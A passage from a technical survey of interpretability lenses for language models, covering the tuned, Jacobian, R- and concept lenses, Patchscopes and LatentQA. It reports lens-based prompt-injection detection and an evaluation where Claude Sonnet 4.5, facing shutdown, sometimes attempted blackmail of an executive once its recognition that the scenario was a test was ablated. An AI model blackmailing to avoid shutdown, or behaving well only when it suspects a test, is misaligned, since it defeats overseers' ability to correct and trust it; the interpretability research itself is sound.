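where P is the model's final distribution for the next token and Q_ℓ the distribution from the lens. The map starts as the identity, which makes it a logit lens, and training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is the model's own prediction, not the word that actually came next, so the map has no incentive to learn facts that the model doesn't use in its predictions.

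The tuned lens was clearly better than the logit lens at predicting the next word. Belrose and colleagues scored both lenses by perplexity, which is lower when a lens gives more probability to the word that follows. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity at every layer. It also gave plausible words for GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it.

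They then tested whether the lens depends on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed those directions from the model's residual stream. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is more support than most probes have, but it shows only that the lens and the model are sensitive to the same directions, not that later layers use the particular words in the readout.

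Belrose and colleagues used both lenses to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model. They recorded how the probability of each answer option changed from layer to layer in Pythia 12B, and trained outlier detectors on normal prompts only. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, one detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. However, a detector that used raw activations from one middle layer, without a lens, did at least as well as the tuned lens on eight of the nine tasks.

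### Skipping ahead to the answer

Training the tuned lens to predict the model's final output can make it less accurate about what the current state represents. Suppose the state at layer 10 represents France, and a later layer looks up the capital. If states like this one usually lead to "Paris", training will push the lens to map the France direction to the unembedding row for "Paris". The readout at layer 10 is then "Paris", even though the model has not yet retrieved it, and "France" may never appear.

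The two-word example shows why the training objective can't prevent this. The same matrix minimises the loss whether the later swap is only a change of coordinates or a step of reasoning from one concept to another. In the first case, the state (3, 1) already meant "dog" and the tuned lens decodes it correctly. In the second, the lens hides the reasoning step.

Barez and colleagues cite *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* for the finding that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more aggressively than the logit lens. The cited paper proposes a different map, the Jacobian lens, based on how small changes to a state affect later outputs. Skipping ahead does no harm when the goal is to forecast the output from a middle layer, but it matters a great deal when checking whether the model used France as an intermediate step.

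### OmniLens and the cost of covering a whole model

A full matrix A_ℓ has d² entries, where d is the length of the residual stream vector. In Llama-3.3-70B, d is 8,192, so each lens needs 67 million parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) wanted lenses at six points in each of the model's 80 layers, including the inputs and outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, plus one at the embedding and one at the final normalisation. With full matrices, these 482 lenses would have needed 32 billion parameters, and 388 GB of memory for the parameters and their training state.

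Their method, OmniLens, restricts each map to

$$A = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,UV$$

where I is the identity, U has d rows and r columns, V has r rows and d columns, and α is a fixed scale. With r = 64, the map reads 64 numbers from the activation and uses them to add a correction along at most 64 directions, leaving the rest as it was. Each lens on the 70-billion-parameter model then has 2dr + d parameters, or about 1.06 million, and all 482 together have 509 million.

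The same formula applies to the residual stream, an attention output and an MLP output because all three have length d, but their readouts have different meanings. An MLP output is only one term in the sum that forms the residual stream, so a lens on it shows what one can predict about the final output from that term alone.

OmniLens also reduces the memory needed to compute the training objective. The KL divergence sums over all 128,256 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, for every position and every lens. One way to save memory is to keep only the k tokens that the model considers most probable and rescale both distributions to sum to one over this set. The objective then doesn't penalize the map for putting probability on tokens outside the set. On GPT-2 Small, keeping only 512 tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.8 GB but raised the average KL divergence in the first four layers from 1.02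 to 1.63.

Pettyjohn and colleagues' preferred version also samples from the remaining tokens:

$$\hat D = \sum_{v \in H} P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)} \;+\; \frac{1-P_H}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{P(t_i)}{Q(t_i)}$$

H is the set of most probable tokens, and P_H is their total probability. The tokens t₁ to t_m are sampled from the rest of the vocabulary in proportion to the model's probabilities. If H holds 90% of the probability, the m sampled tokens represent the other 10%. The average of this estimate over many draws equals the full KL divergence, so the objective is noisier but otherwise unchanged. With 256 tokens in H and 256 samples, training took 8.2 GB, and the divergence in the first four layers was 1.06, close to the 1.02 of the full objective. The last layer was slightly worse than with the method that uses fewer resources (0.067 vs. 0.050).

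The lenses still work worst in the early layers. On GPT-2 Small, the rank-64 lens and a full-matrix lens agreed on the top-ranked token for 88.8% of tokens at the last layer, but only 56.7% at layer 0. The full-matrix lens is also least accurate in the early layers, perhaps because attention has not yet brought over information that the final prediction depends on, which no map can supply. The 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter model cover its whole depth, but nobody knows how closely they match full-matrix lenses, because training one for comparison would take too much memory.

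A trained lens's score on its training objective does not determine which word a reader will see. In these experiments, the low-rank lenses for GPT-2 Small at r = 384 have as many parameters as the full-matrix ones and predict the model's output about equally well, with an average KL divergence of 0.539 against 0.543. But the two kinds of lens rank different tokens first about 21% of the time.

### Where a behaviour shows and where one can change it

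Pettyjohn and colleagues used their lenses to look for the parts of a model that produce toxic text. They ran 200 toxic prompts, decoded the parts' activations and counted toxic words among the 50 highest-ranked tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, five attention heads accounted for about 35% of the toxic words found across all heads. They then subtracted a direction associated with toxic vocabulary at the places they had identified with the lenses, and scored the toxicity of the text the model then generated.

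Visible toxicity was a poor guide to where to intervene. MLP outputs showed the fewest toxic words, but changing them reduced toxicity by 34%, about three times as much as the earlier method that targeted only attention heads. MLP inputs showed many toxic words, but changing them made the text more toxic. A likely reason is that an MLP block's input is a copy of the residual stream, so toxic words visible there may have come from any earlier layer. Editing the copy changes the block's input but not the stream itself.

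Across the six kinds of component, visibility and effect had a rank correlation of −0.43. With so few kinds, a correlation this size could easily arise by chance, so it does not establish that visible places are generally worse targets, but it weakens the assumption that they are better. The best target also differed between models. Attention inputs worked best in GPT-2 but had almost no effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the five strongest heads held only about 10% of the signal, and removing the flagged heads did no better than removing random ones.

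In another experiment, the lens did help to choose which layer to change. Some questions require a model to recall an intermediate fact that the prompt doesn't state. Pettyjohn and colleagues recorded how the activations changed when the prompt stated the fact, and added the difference to the residual stream on the original prompt. They chose the layer where, according to the lens, stating the fact raised the probability of the answer most. When they added four times the difference, choosing the layer this way gave 61% of the best achievable gain in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 34% for always using the last layer. At normal strength, however, the last layer was the best choice, so the lens wasn't needed.

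They also repeated the prompt-injection test on GPT-2 and Llama models. On the five tasks where Belrose and colleagues had reported near-perfect detection, the logit lens scored at least 0.995, about the same as the trained lenses. The large gap reported in 2023 seems specific to the Pythia models.

### One state, two fitting texts, two words

A trained lens depends on the texts used to fit it. In a preliminary check, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that using a different collection of texts made a negligible difference to the KL divergence, and they suggest that the quality of a lens depends mainly on the model's representations. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, examined the decoded words and found a much larger effect.

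They fitted Jacobian lenses on 100 English texts and 100 Chinese texts and applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English-fitted lens gave "London" and the Chinese-fitted one gave "伦敦" (London). To see how much of the disagreement came from using different texts rather than different languages, they also compared lenses fitted on separate sets of texts in the same language. The table shows how often two lenses ranked different tokens first on 80 prompts, at four layers of Ministral-3-8B.

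| Texts used to fit the two lenses | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and other English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and other Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

English and German share an alphabet, but lenses fitted on the two languages still disagreed on up to 87% of prompts in Qwen3.5-9B, even after He and colleagues excluded words that look alike in both. Using 300 texts instead of 100 left the rates about the same. Ridge lenses, which are linear maps related to the tuned lens, disagreed between English and Chinese on up to 94% of prompts. The logit lens has no fitted map, so it does not depend on the language used for fitting, but it also does not correct for changes of coordinates.

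These results bear on whether multilingual models "think" in English. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* took English words decoded from a Chinese prompt as evidence that the intermediate computation was in English. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, He and colleagues got mostly Latin script with the English-fitted lens and mostly Chinese script with the Chinese-fitted one. This split was less frequent with 300 texts. Even so, the language of a decoded word is poor evidence about the language of the computation unless lenses fitted on several languages agree.

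### Splitting the scores into shared features

He and colleagues looked for something that the two lenses might have in common beneath the different words. Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, leaves the lens alone and decomposes the unembedding. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each token's row w_v as the average row μ, plus a weighted sum of a few feature directions d_i, plus a remainder r_v. The score of token v then splits into

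$$w_v \cdot \tilde h = \mu \cdot \tilde h + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(d_i \cdot \tilde h) + r_v \cdot \tilde h$$

where h̃ is the state after the lens's map and the normalisation, and z_{v,i} is the weight of feature i in the row for v. Suppose the rows for "London" and "伦敦" both contain the same feature with weight 2, and the state's projection onto it is 3. The feature adds 6 to both scores, and smaller terms decide which token wins.

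In the London example, the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens. Across all prompts and tested layers where the English and Chinese lenses disagreed, this was true in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. Many of the disagreements therefore look smaller when we compare leading features instead of top tokens. In the other cases the leading features also differed, so the results still depend partly on the text used to fit the lens.

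The decomposition can also separate meanings that share a token. After a prompt about a programmer reporting a crash, the logit lens score for "bug" in Qwen3.5-2B is 20.37 higher than the score for "insect". The features contribute 20.43 to this difference and the remainder contributes −0.06. The leading features relate to software defects. On a benchmark of 20 ambiguous words, He and colleagues used eight features per sense to identify the intended sense with 89.9% accuracy, compared with 40.8% when they chose the features using shuffled labels.

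However, the explanations involve far more features than a reader will go through. In the models tested, it typically took 65 to 107 features to account for 80% of the contributions to a score. The features reproduced the difference between two tokens' scores with the right sign and less than 50% error in 72 to 81% of cases, depending on the model. That is 9 to 17 percentage points more than the best simpler decomposition, but it leaves about a quarter of the differences poorly explained. As with other sparse autoencoders, retraining with another random seed changes the individual features.

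Sparse Readout Prism also takes the state that the lens produces as given. If a tuned lens has already converted a representation of France into one of Paris, the features will explain the score of "Paris" but will not recover France.

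## The Jacobian lens and what a state disposes the model to say

A tuned lens learns what the states at a layer usually lead to, so it can give "Paris" when the state represents only France. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, replaces this learned prediction with a measured effect. Its Jacobian lens, or J-lens, ranks words by how much more likely the model would become to produce them, now or later in the text, if the state changed slightly in some direction.

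### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose we add a tiny amount to one entry of the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention heads carry some of it to later positions. Every entry of the final stream h_L at position t or later may shift slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of these shifts, each divided by the original change. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also computes the Jacobian.

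Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over a collection of prompts x, over starting positions t, and over end positions r that are the same as t or later:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}_{x,\,t,\,r \ge t}\; \frac{\partial\, h_L^{(r)}(x)}{\partial\, h_\ell^{(t)}(x)}$$

They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, although 10 sequences were enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses at finding hidden intermediate concepts. The result is one square matrix per layer, which takes the place of all the layers above:

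$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens. Row w of W_U J_ℓ is the lens vector of token w, written v_w. It is a direction in the residual stream at layer ℓ. The lens ranks tokens by the dot product of v_w with the state h, from largest to smallest.

In the two-word model that defeated the logit lens, the later layers swap the two entries of the state, so the final state is (h₂, h₁). The Jacobian of that swap is

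$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the J-lens correctly gives "dog". If the later layers instead always add (0, 3), the Jacobian is the identity, because a constant does not depend on the state. The J-lens then gives "cat" although the model outputs "dog". The constant that a tuned lens would learn here is the same for every input, though, so it carries no information about this state. This helps explain why the J-lens is a poor forecaster. Through most of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it matched the model's next-token predictions less well than even the logit lens did.

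### What averaging keeps and what it removes

The Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general effect with whatever that prompt happens to do with it. Suppose that one unit of direction u raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in every context. One unit of direction v raises the score of "never" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect of u is 0.5, and the average effect of v is

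$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = 0$$

Now take a state with one unit of u and four units of v. In every context, v moves the score of "never" by 8 points, sixteen times as much as u moves the score of "spider". But v does not appear in the lens, which shows only "spider". Averaging also shrinks effects that are large but rare. A direction that adds 10 points in only one context out of a hundred has an average effect of 0.1 points.

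The same cancellation can stop the lens from skipping ahead to the answer. A push along the France direction favours "Paris" when the prompt asks for a capital, but other words when it asks for a language or a currency, so no single answer dominates the average. On a prompt about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts whose hidden intermediates were known. The J-lens recovered the most intermediates on all six, but was only modestly better than the logit lens on two.

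*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes how averaging favours directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. In open models, the lens directions were more consistent than random ones. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a few pairs of positions account for most of the Jacobian's magnitude. It treats the other pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out of the average.

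### Reading a silent calculation

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 in its head. The model's output contained only the copied sentence. They applied the lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". The earlier readable layers gave "arithmetic" and "math", later ones gave "nine", and still later ones "seven". In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the next piece of the sentence.

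Across many similar trials, the target almost never reached the top of the readout when the prompt didn't mention it. When the prompt told the model to ignore the target, it still appeared, but rarely. However, mentioning the target without any instruction put it in the readout nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. So the "nine" is good evidence that the model worked on the sum, but weaker evidence that the instruction caused this.

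A ranked list can be repetitive. There are more tokens than dimensions, so lens vectors overlap, and a single concept may fill the top places with "limit", "limits" and "Limit". When the researchers wanted an inventory of separate concepts, they approximated the state as a sum of a few lens vectors:

$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\,v_{w_i}, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

Here k is usually at most 25. Once "limit" is in the sum, "limits" improves the approximation very little and tends to drop out.

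The J-space is the set of all states that such a sum can match exactly. Despite its name, it is not a subspace of the residual stream, because adding two states that each need 25 lens vectors can give a state that needs 50, which is outside the set. Without the restriction to a few vectors with positive weights, the lens vectors could typically reproduce any state. An activation's J-space component is the sum closest to it, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that component.

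### Swapping one concept for another

The lens vectors can also be used to edit a state. To exchange concept s for concept t, put their lens vectors side by side in a matrix V. Multiplying the state by the pseudo-inverse of V gives two coordinates, c, which measure how much of each vector the state contains. The edit is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where σ swaps the two coordinates. If the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), the state (3, 1, 5) has coordinates 3 and 1 and becomes (1, 3, 5). The third entry does not change.

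On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. After Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

The first systematic test used a simpler task, in which the model had to think of an item from a category such as sports and then name it. The researchers swapped the chosen item for another that was not among the model's ten most likely outputs. In 88% of trials, the new item moved into the top five. This result is less impressive given that the lens vector for "rugby" is by construction a direction that tends to make the model say "rugby".

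To get a concept vector that did not come from the lens, the researchers recorded the model's activation just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space component, built from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. When all edits were scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space component succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

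They also ran a version of this test on 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider. In this version, the J-space component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance. A swap counted as a success only if the new answer became the model's first choice.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
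| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The two-step results are the stronger evidence, because the definition of the lens does not guarantee that a hidden "spider" determines a number. The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by making later layers write the concept back into the J-space. In a separate set of 50 two-step prompts, swapping lens vectors changed the answer as intended in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

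Swapping intermediate concepts, such as the animal, took effect about 17% earlier than swapping answers, such as the number of legs. This suggests that the model first represents the animal and then looks up its number of legs. If the animal swap worked only because the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6", both swaps should work at the same depth.

One edit can also change several kinds of answer. Swapping France for China made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the same kind of swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, but number-word swaps worked in none of 48 at normal strength.

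The failure with numbers is relevant to the silent calculation. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the token vectors do not match. The evidence is better for a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Gurnee and colleagues gave to Opus 4.5. The lens's top-ranked value was 21 at first, then 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the end. Activation patching showed that these were the depths at which each value mattered.

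### Present in the readout but unused

A word can appear in the readout without affecting how the model performs a task. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its intermediate states while it processed the question. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so researchers could not tell from the readout alone which tasks depended on it.

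The model can also use information that does not appear in the lens at all. When it continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when it was asked how many characters a line had. For one passage it answered 46, but after a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties, it answered 65. The same swap did not move the line breaks.

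In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" to those on the user's message. In most trials, the model named the added concept when it reported what it had detected. It did not say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the vector made the word available without forcing the model to say it.

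### Removing the J-space

To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active lens vectors at each position and removed the activation's projection onto each, over a band of layers. They left in place the vectors for any of the model's ten most likely output tokens at that position, since removing those would block the answer directly. The strength of the ablation depended on how many layers it covered.

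Even the heaviest ablation left Sonnet 4.5 close to its normal scores on answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, copying answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether sentences are grammatical. Ablation lowered its scores well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 on decoding Caesar ciphers, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, translating and writing sonnets. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Ablation reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, perhaps because the written steps replaced some of what it would otherwise keep in the J-space.

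The researchers interpret this as a split between automatic and flexible processing. The trivia result fits that account poorly, because trivia questions largely test recall, and *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) lists recalling simple facts among the things that mostly do not involve the J-space. The model can also answer the undamaged tasks by choosing a label or copying from the text, whereas most of the damaged tasks require it to produce its own words. Lens vectors are partly directions for words the model may produce later, so the ablation may also have made those words harder to produce. The targeted swaps are better evidence about reasoning than the task scores are.

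A more practical use of ablation is to test whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The lens gave "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed a set of directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. This suggests that recognising the test contributed to the good behaviour. It does not isolate the effect of a belief the model doesn't write down, because the ablation also makes the model less likely to write "fake" in its reasoning, and that reasoning influences what it does next.

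### Capacity and the unread remainder

To measure how much the J-space can hold at once, Gurnee and colleagues approximated an activation as a sum of lens vectors, adding vectors until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors. These vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activation's variance than the same number of random directions did.

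A set of 25 lens vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the lens at any comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at a single layer. When it read a list of animals, almost all 80 words in the category appeared after the first few, including animals it had not read yet. The lens vectors seem to have represented the category through its members.

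The 10% figure is a poor measure of importance, since 6–7% of a concept vector's variance carried most of the vector's effect on what the model named. But the rest of the activation also matters. A sentence in the past tense moved a probe for tense by about six standard deviations, even after the researchers removed the probe's J-space component, while "past" stayed far down the lens ranking. Conversely, telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python brought "python" into the lens but barely moved the corresponding probe. Many of the sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space tracked details such as the loop variable in a program or the first digit of a page range. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the J-space, so a readout that shows no harmful plan does not establish that the model has none.

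Even good readouts leave out structure. A reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" cannot tell from those words how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the top words at some positions, and did not study systematically how often this happens. The language of a readout is also not reliable evidence of the language the model is computing in. On a Chinese question about the opposite of "small", swapping the English vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 (big) to 长 (long). The English-labelled directions therefore affected the answer, but the swap does not show that the model was computing in English, because the texts used to fit a lens influence the language of its words.

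### The name "global workspace"

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which many specialised brain processes work separately, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel in the J-space's small capacity, its use in many tasks, and the way MLP blocks amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, hold that a conscious machine would need both global availability, which is the capacity to select information for flexible use, and self-monitoring. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they call the finding a landmark and see clear signs of the first property and preliminary signs of the second. They also list differences from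 the brain: the J-space has no dedicated neurons, its 25 concepts exceed the three or four items of human working memory, and a transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain a thought in the brain. They had also asked for evidence of "ignition", a sudden all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. Later experiments with blended inputs showed the middle layers settling sharply on one interpretation, but Dehaene and Naccache still consider ignition not fully demonstrated. The evidence for the readouts and swaps does not depend on whether the J-space is called a global workspace. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has the brain's full architecture, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

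### Open models and the early layers

Most of these experiments used Anthropic's own models, which outside researchers cannot inspect, but the method is easy to reproduce. In the same collection of commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. *JLence*, a code project, rebuilds the lens and its experiments from scratch on a single Mac, for Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* lets anyone explore the readouts of open models, including Qwen's readouts on the spider question. However, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the results did not hold for that much older model. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and say they do not know how the J-space changes with size, so this failure does not contradict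 their results, but it may limit how far those results generalise.

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* shows that the lens causes at least some of the problem. The R-lens changes only the backward pass that computes the Jacobian. For example, it treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant and simplifies the gradient of the MLP's nonlinear function. These changes are meant to keep errors from building up as the calculation works back through many layers.

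On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gave "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not give it until layer 14. At the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed it at that word. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size. In an ablation test on 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens directions for the intermediate concept usually lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions.

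An early "Japan" may just be an association with the word "sushi" rather than a completed step of reasoning. But it does show that early states can contain readable words, which the J-lens results had left in doubt.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has vectors only for tokens, so it can show "black" for both "black hole" and "blackmail", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Adding the vectors of the parts does not solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same sum.

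Gurnee and colleagues' template lens builds a vector for any word on a fixed list, which in their case had about 12,700 entries. Claude writes passages that end just before the word would appear, and the researchers average the activations at the end of those passages. They then compute

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where μ_w is the average for word w, μ the average over all words, and Σ the covariance of the activations. The inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot whatever the word, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Like the tuned lens, though, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, perhaps because its vectors reflect whatever tends to precede a word.

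*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) avoids the fixed list by having the model generate candidate concepts. Its method, Concept Lens, takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens as possible beginnings and has the model complete them, given the original prompt. For a prompt describing the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, "black" leads to the candidate "black hole". Concept Lens then gives the model a fixed instruction to remember the candidate, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. It uses the activations on that sentence to get a vector for the candidate and compares this vector with the original state.

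Across 2,400 prompts and five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, Concept Lens ranked the hidden concept in the top ten in at least one middle layer 36.6% of the time when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Most failures occurred because the model never proposed the right candidate. When Gong and colleagues added that candidate to the list by hand, it reached the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and the lens. The model is given the prompt when it proposes candidates, so a sensible phrase may come from the prompt alone, and only the comparison with the original state links the phrase to the activation.

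For both puzzles in one pair, the model answered that Noor was the youngest, although one of the puzzles contradicted itself. Concept Lens produced "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the other.

Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens uses a language model trained to write the phrases. They rewarded the model for phrases whose vectors added up to approximately the original activation. On activations from the assistant's replies, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average, after a rescaling that evens out the directions. In the blackmail scenario, where the J-lens showed only "black", one phrase was "personal leverage over him". The method requires training two extra models, one to write the phrases and another to turn them into vectors.

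## Language models that answer questions about activations

A verbaliser takes an activation and writes text about it. It can answer a question such as "What is the model uncertain about?" with a sentence instead of a class label or a list of words. The simplest verbaliser is the model itself, without extra training, because its later layers already turn activations into text.

### Patchscopes: moving a state into another prompt

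Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, ran a model twice. In the first run they saved the residual stream h at one position and layer ℓ. In the second, the model processed a different prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and at a chosen layer ℓ* they overwrote the state at the question mark:

$$\bar h^{\,\ell^*}_{?} \leftarrow f(h^{\ell})$$

Here f is usually the identity, and the layers above ℓ* run as normal. The examples set up a pattern of repetition, so if h represents "CEO", the model should continue with "CEO". Other prompts extract other information. For example, if the state for "United States" replaces the x in "The largest city in x", the model should name New York City.

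The logit lens is a special case of Patchscopes in which the state goes straight to the last layer. Patchscopes can also pass the state through some of the layers in between, but without its original context. From layer 10 onwards, the repetition prompt predicted the model's next token better than the logit lens or a trained linear map in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. Before layer 10, it was no better than the logit lens.

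Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared Patchscopes, which needed no training data, with linear probes on 12 kinds of factual and common-sense knowledge. Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six and worse on one. On naming companies' chief executives, it scored 47.8%, against 5.0% for the probe. However, half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for fitting the probe. The scoring was also more lenient for Patchscopes, which was marked correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens after insertion at any layer, while the probe had one guess.

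Patchscopes can also describe a state that no single token captures. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" and had Vicuna 13B describe it. From layers 1 and 2 it wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", from layer 5 it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and from layer 6 it described Diana herself, with her dates. The state at the last token seems to incorporate words from further back at later layers. But the layers after the insertion can add information, so Diana's dates may have been in the state, or those layers may have supplied them once the state identified her.

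*SelfIE* (2024) presents a parallel method, which also inserts a state into a prompt that asks the model to interpret it.

A model that has not been trained to read activations can misread a state because its training did not include such inputs. In ordinary use, a layer-15 state occurs only at layer 15, among other states from the same text. A Patchscope may insert it at layer 3, among states from an unrelated prompt. Layer 4 then processes it as if layer 3 had produced it, and a direction that represents one thing at layer 15 may represent another at layer 3. The model still writes fluent text, so the fluency of its answer does not reveal the error.

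*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports such a failure. The researchers averaged the states of Qwen3-4B over a whole document and inserted the average into a new prompt. When asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt instead introduced a scientific abstract for the model to continue, the outputs contained some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 collapsed into repetition. This is a hard case because an average over a document is an especially unfamiliar input for the model.

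### LatentQA: training the reader

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a model to answer questions about activations. Each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. To make one, they put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, before a conversation and recorded the target model's activations. A language model that could see the instruction wrote the question and answer, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and a description of the tone.

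Some of the dataset's 16,732 examples omitted the activations at the instruction. For these, the verbaliser had to detect the pirate persona from the activations at the user's message or the reply, where attention had carried some trace of the instruction.

The verbaliser starts as a copy of the target. For activations H, a question q and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_n, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\phi\big(y_j \mid H,\, q,\, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}\big)$$

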